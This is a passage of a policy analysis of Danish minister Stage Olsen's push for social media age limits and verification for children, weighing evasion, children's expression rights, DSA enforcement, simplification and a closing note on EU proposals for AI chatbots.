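Children already lie about their age, and B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026) reports that von der Leyen has acknowledged they can get around age limits. Stage Olsen used this to argue for verification, since seven in ten minors had got past a system that only asked their age. Her figures show that self-declaration fails, but they don't measure how many children would evade a real check, for example by borrowing an older sibling's phone or account.

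Egelund has made a more modest case for the limit. She expects it to stop some use and to change norms so that children start on social media later. On that view, the law could be worthwhile even if many children evaded it, because parents would find it easier to say no when other parents did the same.

### Children's right to information and expression

Danish law professor Frederik Waage thinks the September draft neglects children's right to express themselves and may conflict with the constitution, according to Bundgaard (2026), in *Juraprofessor*. Anne Mette Thorhauge of the University of Copenhagen says in Jagonews24 that social media is a civic space for young people, so restricting access could affect their participation in democracy. The French court found that France's ban disproportionately restricted freedom of expression. Its ruling does not bind Denmark, and France has since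 redrafted its law, but the Danish draft raises much the same question of whether the restriction is proportionate.

Stage Olsen told the Associated Press that the plan was "not about excluding children from everything digital" and was meant to keep them away from harmful content. This is her weakest reply, because a minimum age for a platform also blocks children from its harmless content. The exception for parents would have partly answered this objection, at least for children aged 13 and 14, but the current draft no longer includes it.

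### Enforcing the law that already exists

Others shared Estonia's view that the EU should first use its existing rules. A policy brief by interface points to an "increasingly dense" set of measures for minors, including the DSA, data protection law and the AI Act. Part of the problem is also how platforms make money. According to Euronews (2026), many aim mainly at adults and rely on advertising revenue, a model that fosters dependence in younger users. An age limit would leave that model unchanged for everyone old enough to join.

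Stage Olsen's ministry supplied some of the best evidence for changing the design of social media apps. Its white paper cites a study by the Danish competition and consumer authority in which a six-second wait before a social media app opened cut use by 36 percent. A young person who spends three hours a day on social media would spend 65 minutes less.

She called for both enforcement and new rules, along with limits on addictive design, and said that technology companies had already had many chances to act. The enforcement record gives her some support. Between the DSA taking effect and September 2025, the Commission opened 46 cases against large technology companies and closed seven. But the Commission would also have to enforce any new duty on the largest platforms, so a new law would not remove that bottleneck. The best argument for a new law is that a regulator can test fairly easily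 whether a platform checks ages, whereas the existing duty to provide "a high level" of safety is much more open to dispute.

### Simplifying the DSA while adding to it

In July 2025, the month she called for mandatory age checks, Stage Olsen also said there were "no sacred cows" in the simplification of EU digital law, including the DSA. The two demands can be compatible, since her examples of simplification were fewer reporting duties and rules that companies could interpret more easily, and neither need weaken the protection of children. The Jutland declaration similarly supports simplification in general but cites an "exceptional need to protect our minors online". A plain duty to verify age might be easier to follow than Article 28, which leaves each platform to work out what is appropriate and proportionate.

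National age limits fit less well with simplification, because platforms could face a different limit in each country, and simplification is supposed to remove such differences. Stage Olsen preferred common EU rules on verification but pursued a Danish limit while she waited for them. Her two positions are compatible partly because she left simplification vague, and her interview with Kroet contains no example of a DSA duty that she would cut.

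### AI chatbots

Stage Olsen appears to have made no public statement about children's use of AI chatbots. The guidelines she welcomed in Brussels warn that chatbots and AI companions built into platforms may create new risks for minors, but the Jutland declaration does not mention them. In September 2026, after she had left office, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would switch AI companions and chatbots off by default for minors and stop these services from simulating relationships in ways that could create emotional dependency, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026). Her case for age checks would also apply to these services, since their providers would need to know which users are children.
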